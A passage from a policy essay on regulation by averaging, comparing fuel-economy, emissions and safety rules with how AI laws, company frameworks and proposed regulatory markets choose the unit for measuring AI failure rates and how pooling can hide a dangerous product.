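Fuel economy is a long-standing case of regulation by average. In 1975, during an oil supply shock, the US Congress set rules to make car makers' fleets more economical and reduce dependence on oil from the Middle East, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The formula is in the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy*. If a maker builds *n*ₖ cars of model *k*, which travel *m*ₖ miles per gallon, then

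average fuel economy = Σ *n*ₖ / Σ (*n*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

Suppose a maker builds 100,000 cars that get 20 miles per gallon and 100,000 that get 60. The simple average is 40, but the formula gives 200,000/(5,000 + 1,667), or 30. The lower figure reflects the fuel the cars burn. Over 12,000 miles each, the first kind of car uses 600 gallons and the second uses 200, an average of 400, or 30 miles per gallon. If the standard is 30, the fleet complies even though half its cars get only 20.

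Even this system doesn't pool everything. The law requires separate averages for a maker's domestic and imported passenger cars, and light trucks have their own standards. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, changes the boundary between cars and trucks. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) explains that many sport utility vehicles and minivans will move from the truck group to the car group in model year 2030. Partly because of this move, the truck standard will fall by 14.4% that year.

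The new rule also reduces the expected average for all new vehicles in model year 2031 from 49.3 to 34.9 miles per gallon. Makers can no longer sell each other credits earned from model year 2028 onwards, so offsetting will mostly happen within a company. Congress had already cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero, so makers have little financial reason to comply, whatever the unit of measurement.

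The European Union's carbon dioxide rules for cars allow wider pooling. According to the European Commission, the target for new cars from 2025 to 2029 is an average of 93.6 grams per kilometre, adjusted for the weight of each maker's cars. A maker that exceeds its target pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registers that year. Makers can also meet a target jointly, and each can average its results over 2025 to 2027.

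Suppose a maker sells 75,000 petrol cars at 130 grams and 25,000 electric cars, which count as zero. Ignoring the adjustments, its average is 97.5 grams, which is 3.9 over the limit, so it owes 3.9 × €95 × 100,000, or about €37 million. If it sells 5,000 more electric cars and still sells 75,000 petrol cars, its average falls to 92.9 and it owes nothing, although its petrol cars emit as much as before. This would be pure dilution if the buyers of the extra electric cars would otherwise have had no car. If they would have bought petrol cars from another company, the extra sales prevent emissions.

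The average emissions of new cars in Europe fell by 28% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of the rise in zero-emission vehicles. We therefore can't infer much from the fall about whether petrol cars became cleaner, but for the climate it doesn't matter which cars produced the reduction.

### One bubble over a whole plant

The US Clean Air Act requires a permit for a new or modified major source of pollution in areas that have missed national air quality standards. A major source emits at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. To get the permit, the operator must meet several conditions, including the lowest emission rate achievable for that kind of source. But the Act left unclear whether a "source" was a whole plant or each piece of equipment in it.

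In 1980, EPA applied both definitions in these areas. An operator needed a permit if a change significantly increased emissions from either the plant or one of its components, even if reductions elsewhere in the plant cancelled the increase. In 1981, under a new administration, EPA let states treat the plant as if a single bubble enclosed it. An operator could then modify one piece of equipment without meeting the permit conditions, as long as the plant's total emissions didn't rise.

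EPA argued that the stricter rule could slow progress by discouraging companies from replacing old equipment. Suppose a plant could replace a boiler that emits 150 tons a year with one that emits 120, and that the lowest achievable level is 60. Under the bubble, the plant installs the 120-ton boiler without a permit. Under the 1980 rule, a new boiler would have to emit no more than 60 tons, so the plant may keep the old one and go on emitting 150. If every such plant would replace its boiler under the bubble, the stricter rule leads to less pollution as long as more than a third of them still replace theirs.

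The bubble survived a legal challenge in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Court found that Congress had expressed no specific intention on the question and that EPA's definition was a reasonable one. It did not decide that offsetting was the better policy, and said that such arguments belonged with legislators and administrators. (The Court abandoned its general rule of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, but left the result on the bubble in place.)

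Two features made this bubble easier to defend than a company-wide one. It covered only equipment on contiguous or adjacent land, so an operator couldn't offset pollution in one town with a reduction in another. States also still had to show progress towards the air quality standards for the whole area. The challengers nevertheless thought the rule was unfair, because a company needed a permit to build a large polluting unit on a new site but might not need one to put the same unit in an old plant.

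### Did emissions trading create pollution hot spots?

California's carbon market, which began in 2013, covers a much larger area than one plant. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but facilities that emit it often also release soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. A refinery that buys permits instead of reducing its emissions can leave its neighbours with dirty air while the state meets its cap. Critics call such places *hot spots*.

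Emissions changed unevenly in the market's first three years, consistent with this concern. In 2022, Inside Climate News' *Why Do Environmental Justice Advocates Oppose Carbon Markets?* covered two reports that warned the market could be worsening pollution in communities that already had too much of it.

The best causal evidence suggests the opposite. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* estimates that the programme lowered emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides by 3% to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017 at the industrial facilities in its sample. NBER's *California's Carbon Market Cuts Inequality in Air Pollution Exposure*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that the market narrowed the gap in pollution between disadvantaged and other communities. These estimates are stronger evidence than the early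 pattern because Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to separate the market's effect from other causes of rising emissions, such as plants producing more as the economy grows.

But the gap between two groups of communities is itself a pooled measure, and it can narrow while the air gets worse beside one refinery. The study is good evidence against the claim that California's market shifted pollution towards disadvantaged communities in general, but it doesn't rule out that some neighbourhoods ended up with worse air.

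A regulator can also limit each plant's emissions while still letting plants trade permits. *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?* considered extra requirements for individual facilities and found that they would probably have little effect on the permit market. That suggests California could add local protection without disrupting the market much. It could also mean that the caps would rarely force a plant to cut its emissions, in which case they would protect few people.

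### Rules that forbid offsetting

NHTSA, which administers the fleet fuel-economy averages, also oversees recalls of vehicles with safety defects. A maker must repair or replace the defective vehicles or refund their owners, even if its other models have a good crash record. The agency thus assesses fuel economy across a maker's fleet but handles each safety defect separately. A gallon saved in any car reduces oil imports equally, whereas a working brake protects only the people in and around that car.

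In aviation and medical implants, a good record in one place doesn't offset a bad one in another. The US limit on catastrophic failures per flight-hour applies to the design of each type of aircraft, so a manufacturer can't use a very safe airliner to make up for an unsafe one. Zimmer Biomet recalled the NexGen knee tray because it performed poorly with some femoral components, even though it worked well with many others.

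### Two limits at once

British safety regulation aims both to protect each person and to limit the damage to society. The practice goes back to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations.

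HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. *Individual risk* is one person's chance of dying from a hazard in a year. HSE regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below 1 in 1,000,000, the risk is broadly acceptable for both. In between, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *Societal risk* concerns accidents that harm many people at once. HSE proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

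Two invented chemical sites show why both limits are useful.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 20,000 |
| Chance of a fatal accident per year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Deaths in such an accident | 1 | 50 |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,600,000 |
| Result for individual risk | unacceptable | broadly acceptable |
| Result for societal risk | passes | intolerable |

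A low societal risk doesn't offset a high individual risk, or the reverse. At site A, one neighbour faces twice the acceptable risk, although the site will probably never kill anyone. At site B, a disaster would kill 50 of the 20,000 residents, and the wind would determine which 50. Each resident's risk is therefore tiny, but the chance of a disaster is too high. Checking only one kind of risk would miss one of the sites.

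Burnup and Smith, two engineering consultants, note that the document clearly defines the boundaries for individual risk but only gives guidance on societal risk. The societal limit applies to a single major activity, such as one chemical plant, so it is not a precedent for pooling across a company. A company with twenty separate plants, each exactly at the limit, could expect a disaster about every 250 years and still comply. An AI regulator that wanted to limit a developer's total risk would have to go further than HSE does.

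### Does the harm mix or stay in one place?

Offsetting is easiest to defend when the source of the harm doesn't affect who bears it, and hardest when each source harms identifiable people. With carbon dioxide, the harm to each person depends on total emissions. Moving a ton from one source to another leaves everyone's harm unchanged, so nobody has a reason to object. With soot, the harm to a source's neighbours depends mainly on that source's emissions. If those rise, the neighbours are worse off, even if emissions elsewhere fall by more.

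This explains most of the pattern. Fleet averages pool a harm that mixes, while recalls address one that doesn't. The Clean Air Act bubble is in between because a plant's neighbours breathe the pollution from all its chimneys. California's market is controversial because the same facilities emit both pollution that mixes and pollution that doesn't.

Most of the AI failures discussed so far harm only the user, but others affect people who never used the product.

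| AI failure | Who bears the harm | Can safety elsewhere offset it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | The user and those close to them | No |
| Writing insecure code | The customer and people whose data the code handles | Rarely |
| Producing fake reviews in bulk | Shoppers across the internet | Largely, if the reviews are similar |
| Helping someone build a biological weapon | Potentially anyone | Only if attackers can't switch products |

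A thousand fewer fake reviews from one product can roughly offset a thousand more from another, because both sets mislead much the same public. If the extra reviews all target one small business, the harm is concentrated there, and the owner can reasonably object to the offset.

Catastrophic misuse is a reason to measure risk across the whole company, because the harm is the same whichever product an attacker uses. Suppose each of five products has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the company's total is about 1 in 2,000. Every product would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the company would exceed that limit if it applied to the total. The total should be a chance per year rather than a rate per conversation, because more harmless conversations would lower the rate without making a catastrophe less likely.

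Even so, strong safeguards in one product may not offset weak ones in another. An attacker may look for the product with the weakest safeguards, whereas pollution doesn't move to the plant with the loosest limits. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, split equally between the assistant and the coding tool, and each product blocks 99%. On average, one attempt succeeds. If the developer raises the assistant's block rate to 99.9% and lets the coding tool's fall to 98.1%, the expected number of successes stays at one if the attackers keep splitting their attempts equally, but rises to 1.9 if they all move to the coding tool. A limit on the total therefore needs to be combined with a minimum level of protection for every product that attackers can reach.

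The argument for a total also extends beyond one company. If ten developers each have a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of enabling a catastrophe, the public's annual risk is about 1 in 200. Cap and trade limits total emissions by setting one cap for all the companies it covers and dividing it among them. But regulators can measure or calculate tons of carbon dioxide fairly well, while estimates of catastrophic AI risk are still unreliable. For now, a regulator could add up the estimates for a company's products to judge how much danger the company poses, without accepting a claimed reduction in one product as a reason for weaker safeguards in another.

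## What unit do AI laws and company safety policies use?

Most AI rules set no numerical limit, so they don't have to specify which products or deployments one would cover. Instead, they require a developer to assess a system or a model and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the laws, codes and company policies described below limits the rate of failures, either for each product or across a developer's pooled deployments. A Chinese standard comes closest, but its limits apply to test questions, not to conversations with users.

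The unit still matters when a threshold isn't numerical, because a risk can look acceptable for a whole model but unacceptable for one of the products that use it.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and run inside many products. The duties for high-risk systems are closer to per-product measurement. An amending law has postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

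The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce its foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, so a low risk of leaking personal data can't offset an unacceptable risk of injury. But a provider could judge the risk of injury once for all users together, even if a small group faced a much higher risk than the rest. The provider has to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but the article doesn't require a separate judgement of whether the risk to them is acceptable.

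If each product in the three-product example were a high-risk system, the developer would have to judge each one separately, and the assistant's nine million conversations would not count in the companion app's favor. If the developer offered all three as a single system, it would judge them together. The Act's emphasis on a system's intended purpose is an argument against merging them, since people use a coding tool and a companion app for very different things.

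Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose and were fixed in advance. The article gives no figure and no denominator, so a provider could propose a limit per user, per decision or per test case. Testing may take place in real-world conditions but doesn't have to, so a system could meet its thresholds in the laboratory and fail more often in use. Providers must take data from monitoring after release into account, but the article sets no maximum failure rate for that stage.

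The Act also requires technical documentation that could reveal masking. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, in a version that predates the July 2026 amendments, requires the documentation to give the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used. Suppose a hiring tool is 96% accurate for most applicants and 70% accurate for a group that makes up 4% of them. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, which looks fine, but the documentation would also have to show the 70%.

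This is the clearest requirement for stratified evaluation in any of these rules, but it has two gaps. The annex sets no minimum accuracy for a group, so a developer has to report the 70% but has not necessarily failed. The annex also requires a description of every form in which the system is on the market, such as a download or software built into a device, but not the accuracy of each form. A developer could therefore report a single accuracy figure for a phone version with an age check and a web version without one.

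### General-purpose models in the European Union

The duties in Article 55 apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use those models. The provider has to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, but the article doesn't set a failure rate.

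The unit here is the model, and the assessment includes risks from its use. Those risks can arise in products that other companies build on the model as well as in the developer's own deployments, so the pool may be larger than the developer's ten million conversations. A pool this wide is suited to assessing catastrophic misuse, but it does less to protect the companion app's users, because 200 failures a month would probably be too few to count as a risk to the Union as a whole.

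Reports of serious incidents could help authorities notice such an app, but the reports alone would not be enough to calculate an incident rate. Article 55 requires information about incidents and possible corrective measures, but not the number of conversations in which incidents could have occurred.

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and those that don't sign up must show it another way. The *Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to identify and analyse the systemic risks from a model and decide whether those risks are acceptable. Signatories set the criteria themselves, and the decision determines whether they go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

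CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria are risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. The provider chooses the level of risk it will accept but must define the tiers in advance, so it can't loosen them just before a release. It should proceed only if every systemic risk is acceptable. A very low risk of helping with a cyberattack therefore can't offset a high risk of helping someone build a biological weapon.

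Fixing the tiers in advance guards against choosing a threshold to fit the result, but it doesn't make thresholds comparable between companies. Two providers could accept different levels of the same risk and both follow the Code. Because the tiers depend on capabilities, they also provide little information about how often a model fails in a particular product.

Under the Code, a provider normally reports on a model before releasing it, but can write a single report for several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. The provider still decides whether the risks from each model are acceptable.

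A template for company safety frameworks by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and includes a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". Comparing a new model with one already assessed makes sense for capabilities. If the new model is no better at finding security flaws, the earlier findings on cyberattacks may still hold. Failure rates are harder to carry over because they also depend on users and safeguards. If a developer put an equally safe model into the companion app but removed the age check in the same update, failures could increase even though the comparison between the models was correct.

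### China's limits on test answers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard from 2024 that sets numerical limits. Developers of generative AI services must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. When tested on a sample of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should not. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse nearly everything.

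The 95% rate is itself pooled, across subjects instead of products. If a test used 500 questions that the model should refuse, the model could answer 25 of them, all about self-harm, and still pass.

The limits also don't determine how often a model fails in use. Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions it should refuse, which is just within the limit, and real questions are as difficult as the test. If such a question comes up in 0.1% of the assistant's conversations and 4% of the companion app's, the failure rates are

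assistant: 0.1% × 5% = 0.5 per 10,000

companion app: 4% × 5% = 20 per 10,000

These are the rates in the three-product example. The same model, with the same test score, can therefore meet the threshold of 1 per 10,000 in one product and exceed it twentyfold in another, only because users ask different questions. A limit on test answers is useful for comparing models, but it can't replace a limit per product.

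### California's three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, places its duties on the developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for its frontier models that describes how it approaches certain high-risk situations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. That figure sets how severe an incident must be, not how often failures may occur. The companion app's failures, which each affect one user, would not add up to such an incident.

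The state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, also from 2025, defines its scope by product category. It applies to operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, whether or not the operator trained the model. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law would cover the companion app but not the coding tool.

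The law therefore singles out the product with the highest failure rate in the example, but it sets no limit on that rate. The number of referrals can't serve as a limit either, because a rise from 100 to 200 could mean that more users were in distress, that the operator had become better at noticing them, or that the app had twice as many users. To interpret the number, the state would need to know at least how many people used the app and how many should have received a referral.

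SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI (enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Auditors that apply must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. The law sets no failure rate and doesn't require developers to hire such an organisation.

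The law refers throughout to "an AI system or model", so it covers both a model and a product built on it, without specifying which to assess. One organisation could audit the model behind all three products and report 0.67 failures per 10,000 conversations, while another could audit the companion app and report 20 per 10,000. Designated organisations must send the agency and the Legislature an annual summary of their standards and methods, so outsiders may learn which unit each one uses. However, the organisations can redact trade secrets and some other information.

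The final law leaves the initial choice of metrics to the auditor, but earlier versions would have given the state more influence. In the version the Assembly Committee considered in July 2026, a public commission would have written the audit standards and published the category, use case or type of system each standard covered. The more demanding standards would have covered whether the level of risk was appropriate for the system's purpose and the people it affected. The commission could therefore have required a separate assessment of companion apps.

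The enacted law also gives audits less legal effect than one earlier version, which would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model or application was certified when the harm occurred. Now, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The choice of unit therefore matters a little less, because a court can still look at the companion app's own record even if an audit of the whole model found nothing wrong.

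The table compares these rules.

| Rule | What is assessed | Deployments covered | Numerical failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Each system, by hazard and overall | Intended use and foreseeable misuse of that system | Thresholds required for testing, but no figure given |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Each model | Use across the EU, potentially including other companies' products | None |
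| Code of Practice | Each model, by type of systemic risk | As above | None; providers define their own risk tiers |
| China's generative AI standard | Answers to test questions | None directly | At least 95% and at most 5% refusals on the two sets |
| California SB 53 | The developer's approach to catastrophic risk | Its frontier models | None |
| California SB 243 | The operator's protocol against self-harm content | Companion chatbots | None; operators report a count of referrals |
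| California SB 813 | The system or model that an auditor assesses | Depends on the auditor's method | None |

A rule for a product category can reach a small company with one dangerous app, but it doesn't add up the risk from everything a large developer runs. SB 53 covers a large developer's frontier models together, but not a small company's companion app, even if the app uses a large developer's model. The two kinds of rule therefore complement each other. A court can also choose a unit that no statute prescribes, as in the New Mexico judgment, which applied the same orders to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp.

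### What companies assess under their own policies

Company policies mostly use the model as their unit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's framework, for example, both rely on capability thresholds. A company can follow such a policy in full without calculating a failure rate for any product.

The GPT-5 test scores OpenAI published in October 2025 are a partial exception, because they are based on a count of unsatisfactory answers. OpenAI breaks them down by model version and conversation topic, but not by product. A business customer's companion app could run on the same model with different instructions and score much worse.

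Anthropic has proposed a rule that combines several units. In a June 2026 framework, which the Assembly Committee quotes, it suggests requiring developers to hire independent evaluators. An evaluator would examine the relevant models and their safeguards and read the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report. It would then publish a review of the report's overall assessment of each category of risk, including whether it disagrees. The evaluator would thus judge each kind of risk a developer poses, using evidence about particular models.

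That is a sensible unit for catastrophic risks. An evaluator with access to safeguard information could also notice that one product is easier to misuse than the others. But the proposal is organised by type of risk, so it would not by itself produce a failure rate for the companion app.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. He called for a qualified third party to run mandatory tests on models above a certain amount of computing power, covering four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The comparison with aircraft could support a numerical threshold, since aviation limits catastrophic failures per flight-hour, but the AI equivalent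 of a flight-hour is less clear. An hour with a coding tool and an hour with a companion app expose users to different dangers, whereas the aviation limit applies to one type of aircraft doing much the same thing on every flight.

### Regulatory markets

If a government did set a numerical threshold, it might leave the measurement to private companies. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose such a system, which they call *regulatory markets*. They first published the idea when Clark worked at OpenAI.

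The government decides what outcome it wants, which can be a principle or a metric, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome. AI companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government checks their results and can suspend or revoke a licence if the results are too poor.

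Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to solve two problems. Governments often lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI, but if industry writes the rules, it also makes political choices for which voters can't hold it accountable. In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals and specialised companies would work out how to reach them. Under SB 813, the state similarly designates private experts, but the bill lacks the two central parts of a regulatory market, a required outcome and a duty to hire someone who can deliver it.

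When a rule requires a particular outcome, compliance depends on the unit of measurement. In this system, the private regulator could pool results across all of a developer's products, and the government could pool results across all of the private regulator's clients. Suppose a private regulator has three clients, the first of which is the developer in the three-product example. The threshold is again 1 failure per 10,000 conversations, and the other numbers are invented.

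| Unit | Conversations | Failures | Failures per 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's companion app | 100,000 | 200 | 20 | fails |
| First developer, all products | 10,000,000 | 668 | 0.67 | passes |
| Second developer | 20,000,000 | 600 | 0.3 | passes |
| Third developer | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 15 | fails |
| All three clients | 31,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.89 | passes |

Pooling by developer shows that the third developer is fifteen times over the threshold, but it hides the companion app. Pooling by client hides both, so the private regulator would keep its licence, and the third developer could truthfully say that its regulator had met the government's target.

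Hadfield and Clark don't discuss whether to pool results by product, developer or client. For banks, they suggest that the government audit random samples of transactions from all the companies a private regulator oversees, to find out how common money laundering is. For self-driving cars, the government would assess how much a private regulator contributes to excessive accidents. Both examples are most naturally read as pooling results across a private regulator's clients.

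A random audit of that kind would often miss the problems in the table. If the government reviewed 10,000 of the 31 million conversations, about 32 would come from the first developer's companion app, and the government would have a 94% chance of seeing none of the app's failures. About 320 would come from the third developer, with a 62% chance of seeing no failures there. Sampling each client separately would help with the third developer, but the companion app would need its own sample.

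Other examples in the proposal use narrower units. For drones with facial recognition, the government could require similar identification rates across demographic groups, which is a form of stratified evaluation. For biological weapons, a private regulator would have to provide high confidence that a model doesn't make such weapons easier to build, so the unit would be the model, with no failure rate. The original version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), includes a hypothetical example in which the search engines Google and Bing have different private regulators that must achieve the same outcomes, so the unit is close to a single product.

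The choice of unit depends partly on how much oversight and testing it requires. Hadfield and Clark see it as an advantage that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. By the rule of three, certifying a failure rate of 1 per 10,000 takes at least 30,000 conversations without a failure. That is 300,000 conversations for ten private regulators and 30 million for 1,000 companies, or more if each company has several products. A government that tested every company itself would lose much of the advantage of overseeing only a few regulators.

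The government could instead require private regulators to test each client and product, and itself recheck a random sample of the results. But private regulators depend on their clients for income, and Hadfield and Clark warn that they might help those clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the inadequate oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as examples of what can go wrong when governments rely on others to check safety. Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is the threat that a private regulator will lose its licence. If the licence depends only on a pooled rate, that threat is weak for small clients, because a private regulator could be lenient with a small client and still meet the target.

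If there were few developers, pooling across a regulator's clients would differ less from pooling across one developer's products. Hadfield and Clark expect that a market with only two or three AI companies could hardly support several competing regulators. A private regulator with only one client could still pool that client's products.

A developer might also be able to hire different private regulators for different products, as the search engine example suggests. The companion app's results would then be separate from the assistant's, which would protect the app's users from masking. For catastrophic misuse, though, the government would have to add up the risks across products itself, because each private regulator would see only the products it was hired to oversee.

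## Which rules catch a concentrated failure, and how can each be gamed?

A government that wanted a numerical limit on AI failures would have to choose its own formula, because there is little to copy in existing rules. The table applies six possible rules to the three-product example and to a small developer whose only product is the same companion app. Rates are per 10,000 conversations.

| Rule | Three-product company | Result | Company with only the app |
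|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate of at most 1 | 0.67 | passes | fails |
| Every product at most 1 | 0.5, 0.2 and 20 | app fails | fails |
| Pooled rate of at most 1, and no product above 5 | 0.67 overall, 20 for the app | app fails | fails |
| Unweighted mean of product rates of at most 1 | 6.9 | fails | fails |
| At most 100 failures per product | 450, 18 and 200 | assistant and app fail | fails |
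| At most 1,000 severity-weighted failures in total | 843 | passes | passes |

The last rule uses Bajaj's weights, which count a critical failure as 3, a medium one as 1 and a low one as half. Suppose that all the app's failures are critical, all the coding tool's are medium and all the assistant's are low. The total is then

450 × 0.5 + 18 × 1 + 200 × 3 = 843.

### What each rule misses

A pooled rate limits the average risk across a company's conversations, but the same app can pass or fail depending on who owns it. The small developer's rate is twenty times the limit. If it sold the app to the larger company, the new owner would pass without changing the app.

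Requiring every product to meet the threshold catches the app no matter who owns it. If developers have to prove compliance, the burden falls mostly on new and small products, which may take months to collect enough conversations. If the regulator has to prove a violation, some dangerous products will run for a while before it can do so. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. The rule can still miss a dangerous group of conversations within a product, such as the assistant's long conversations without an age check.

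The unweighted mean catches the app only because it gives 100,000 conversations the same influence as 9,000,000. The same weighting can hide a dangerous product when that product is large. If the assistant had 1,800 failures (2 per 10,000) and the other two products had none, the mean would be 0.67 and the company would pass, although its pooled rate would be 1.8. The mean is also very sensitive to chance in new products. Suppose a company with only the assistant and the coding tool launches a third product, which has one failure in its first 1,000 conversations. That single failure raises the mean from 0.35 to 3.6, and the company fails.

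A limit of 100 failures per product is the easiest of the six rules for outsiders to check because it needs no record of exposure. But it becomes stricter as a product grows, even if the product gets no more dangerous. The assistant exceeds the limit although its failure rate is half the threshold, and it would have to reduce that rate to 0.11 per 10,000 to comply. The rule is also lenient to small developers, since a product with 5,000 conversations could fail in 2% of them and still pass.

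### An average limit with a cap on each product

The third rule combines a pooled limit on the developer's average with a cap on how far any one product can exceed that average. To comply, the developer would have to reduce the app's failures from 200 a month to 50, compared with 10 if every product had to meet the threshold itself.

The looser cap is easier for new products to meet because testing it takes less data. By the rule of three, 6,000 conversations without a failure are enough to show that a product's failure rate is under 5 per 10,000, while showing that it is under 1 per 10,000 takes 30,000. A product with a true rate of half the threshold, or 0.5 per 10,000, has a 74% chance of completing 6,000 conversations without a failure but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000.

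In exchange, a product can stay at four or five times the threshold indefinitely. The pooled limit restricts the share of a company's conversations that can be in such products. If its other products have a combined rate of 0.473, as in the example, about 12% of its conversations could be in products at the cap before it exceeded the pooled limit. A company with a single product gets no such allowance, because its pooled rate is that product's rate. A small developer's only app would have to meet the limit of 1, while a large competitor could run the same app at 5. A regulator could defend that difference only if it thought the average mattered more than treating similar apps equally.

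*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure to evaluate actions that a language model recommends to the operators of industrial plants. Each recommendation has to pass five tiers of checks, which cover matters such as the evidence for it, the system's authority and the physical consequences. The framework gives an overall score and rank only to recommendations that pass all five tiers, however useful the others might be.

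Applied to products, this would mean checking the caps first and giving the company a pooled score only if every product met its cap. The developer in the example then couldn't advertise its 0.67. But a government concerned with total harm still needs that figure, so it might be better to publish it next to the failed cap. *ADMITBench* also fixes in advance the minimum period over which the evaluator looks for consequences, so that the system under test can't shorten it to leave out delayed ones. A safety threshold needs the same protection, since a developer that could choose its own reporting period would choose one in which its results looked good. The framework is a draft that covers only two plant profiles so far, and it judges single actions instead of failure rates, so it illustrates the design but doesn't show that it would work for a safety threshold.

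### Weighting failures by severity

The company passes with a severity-weighted total of 843, but the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to critical failures. If a critical failure counted as 10 instead of 3, the total would be 2,243 and the company would fail. The result changes at a weight of about 3.8, and the example gives no basis for deciding whether encouraging self-harm is three times or ten times as bad as a medium failure.

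AI safety tests offer little help in choosing the weights. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Of these, 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The reviewers stopped adding benchmarks once new ones revealed no new patterns, so these proportions may not hold for all benchmarks.

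They propose a formula that adds the missing factors:

expected harm = failure rate on the test × prevalence × severity.

Prevalence here combines everything that determines how often a failure of that kind leads to harm in use, including how often people make such requests. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Sonnet complied with 17.4% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 15.3% of its requests about violence or extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, 5.93% involved sexual content and 0.79% involved violence or extremism. Multiplying these rates gives about 103 failures per 10,000 conversations for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism. The estimated failure rates differ more than eightfold, despite similar test scores, because sexual content comes up much more often. These estimates are rough, since real requests may be easier or harder than the test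 requests.

Severity is harder to estimate. In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot platform roughly $10,000 a year. They base the severity on 202 damages awards in US copyright cases. The typical award was about $32,000, but they consider a range from $345 to $2.9 million. Using the low or high end of that range instead would give a yearly cost of about $100 or about $1,000,000, so the choice of severity matters more than any plausible error in the failure rate.

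The typical award also understates the expected loss, which depends on the average, because a few very large awards pull the average up. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the range suggests, the average is about thirteen times the typical award. A regulator could make the same mistake with the companion app. Most of its failures may upset someone for an evening, while one in a thousand might contribute to a death, so a weight based on the usual outcome would greatly understate the expected harm.

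The result also depends on who assigns the weights. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same AI responses less toxic than women did. They argue that such disagreement is informative and that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

Even with good weights, a company-wide total doesn't measure how concentrated failures are. The app stands out in the total because its failures happen to be severe. If they were as mild as the assistant's, the total would be 343, even though the app's users would still face forty times the assistant's failure rate. Applying the weights within each product would avoid this problem.

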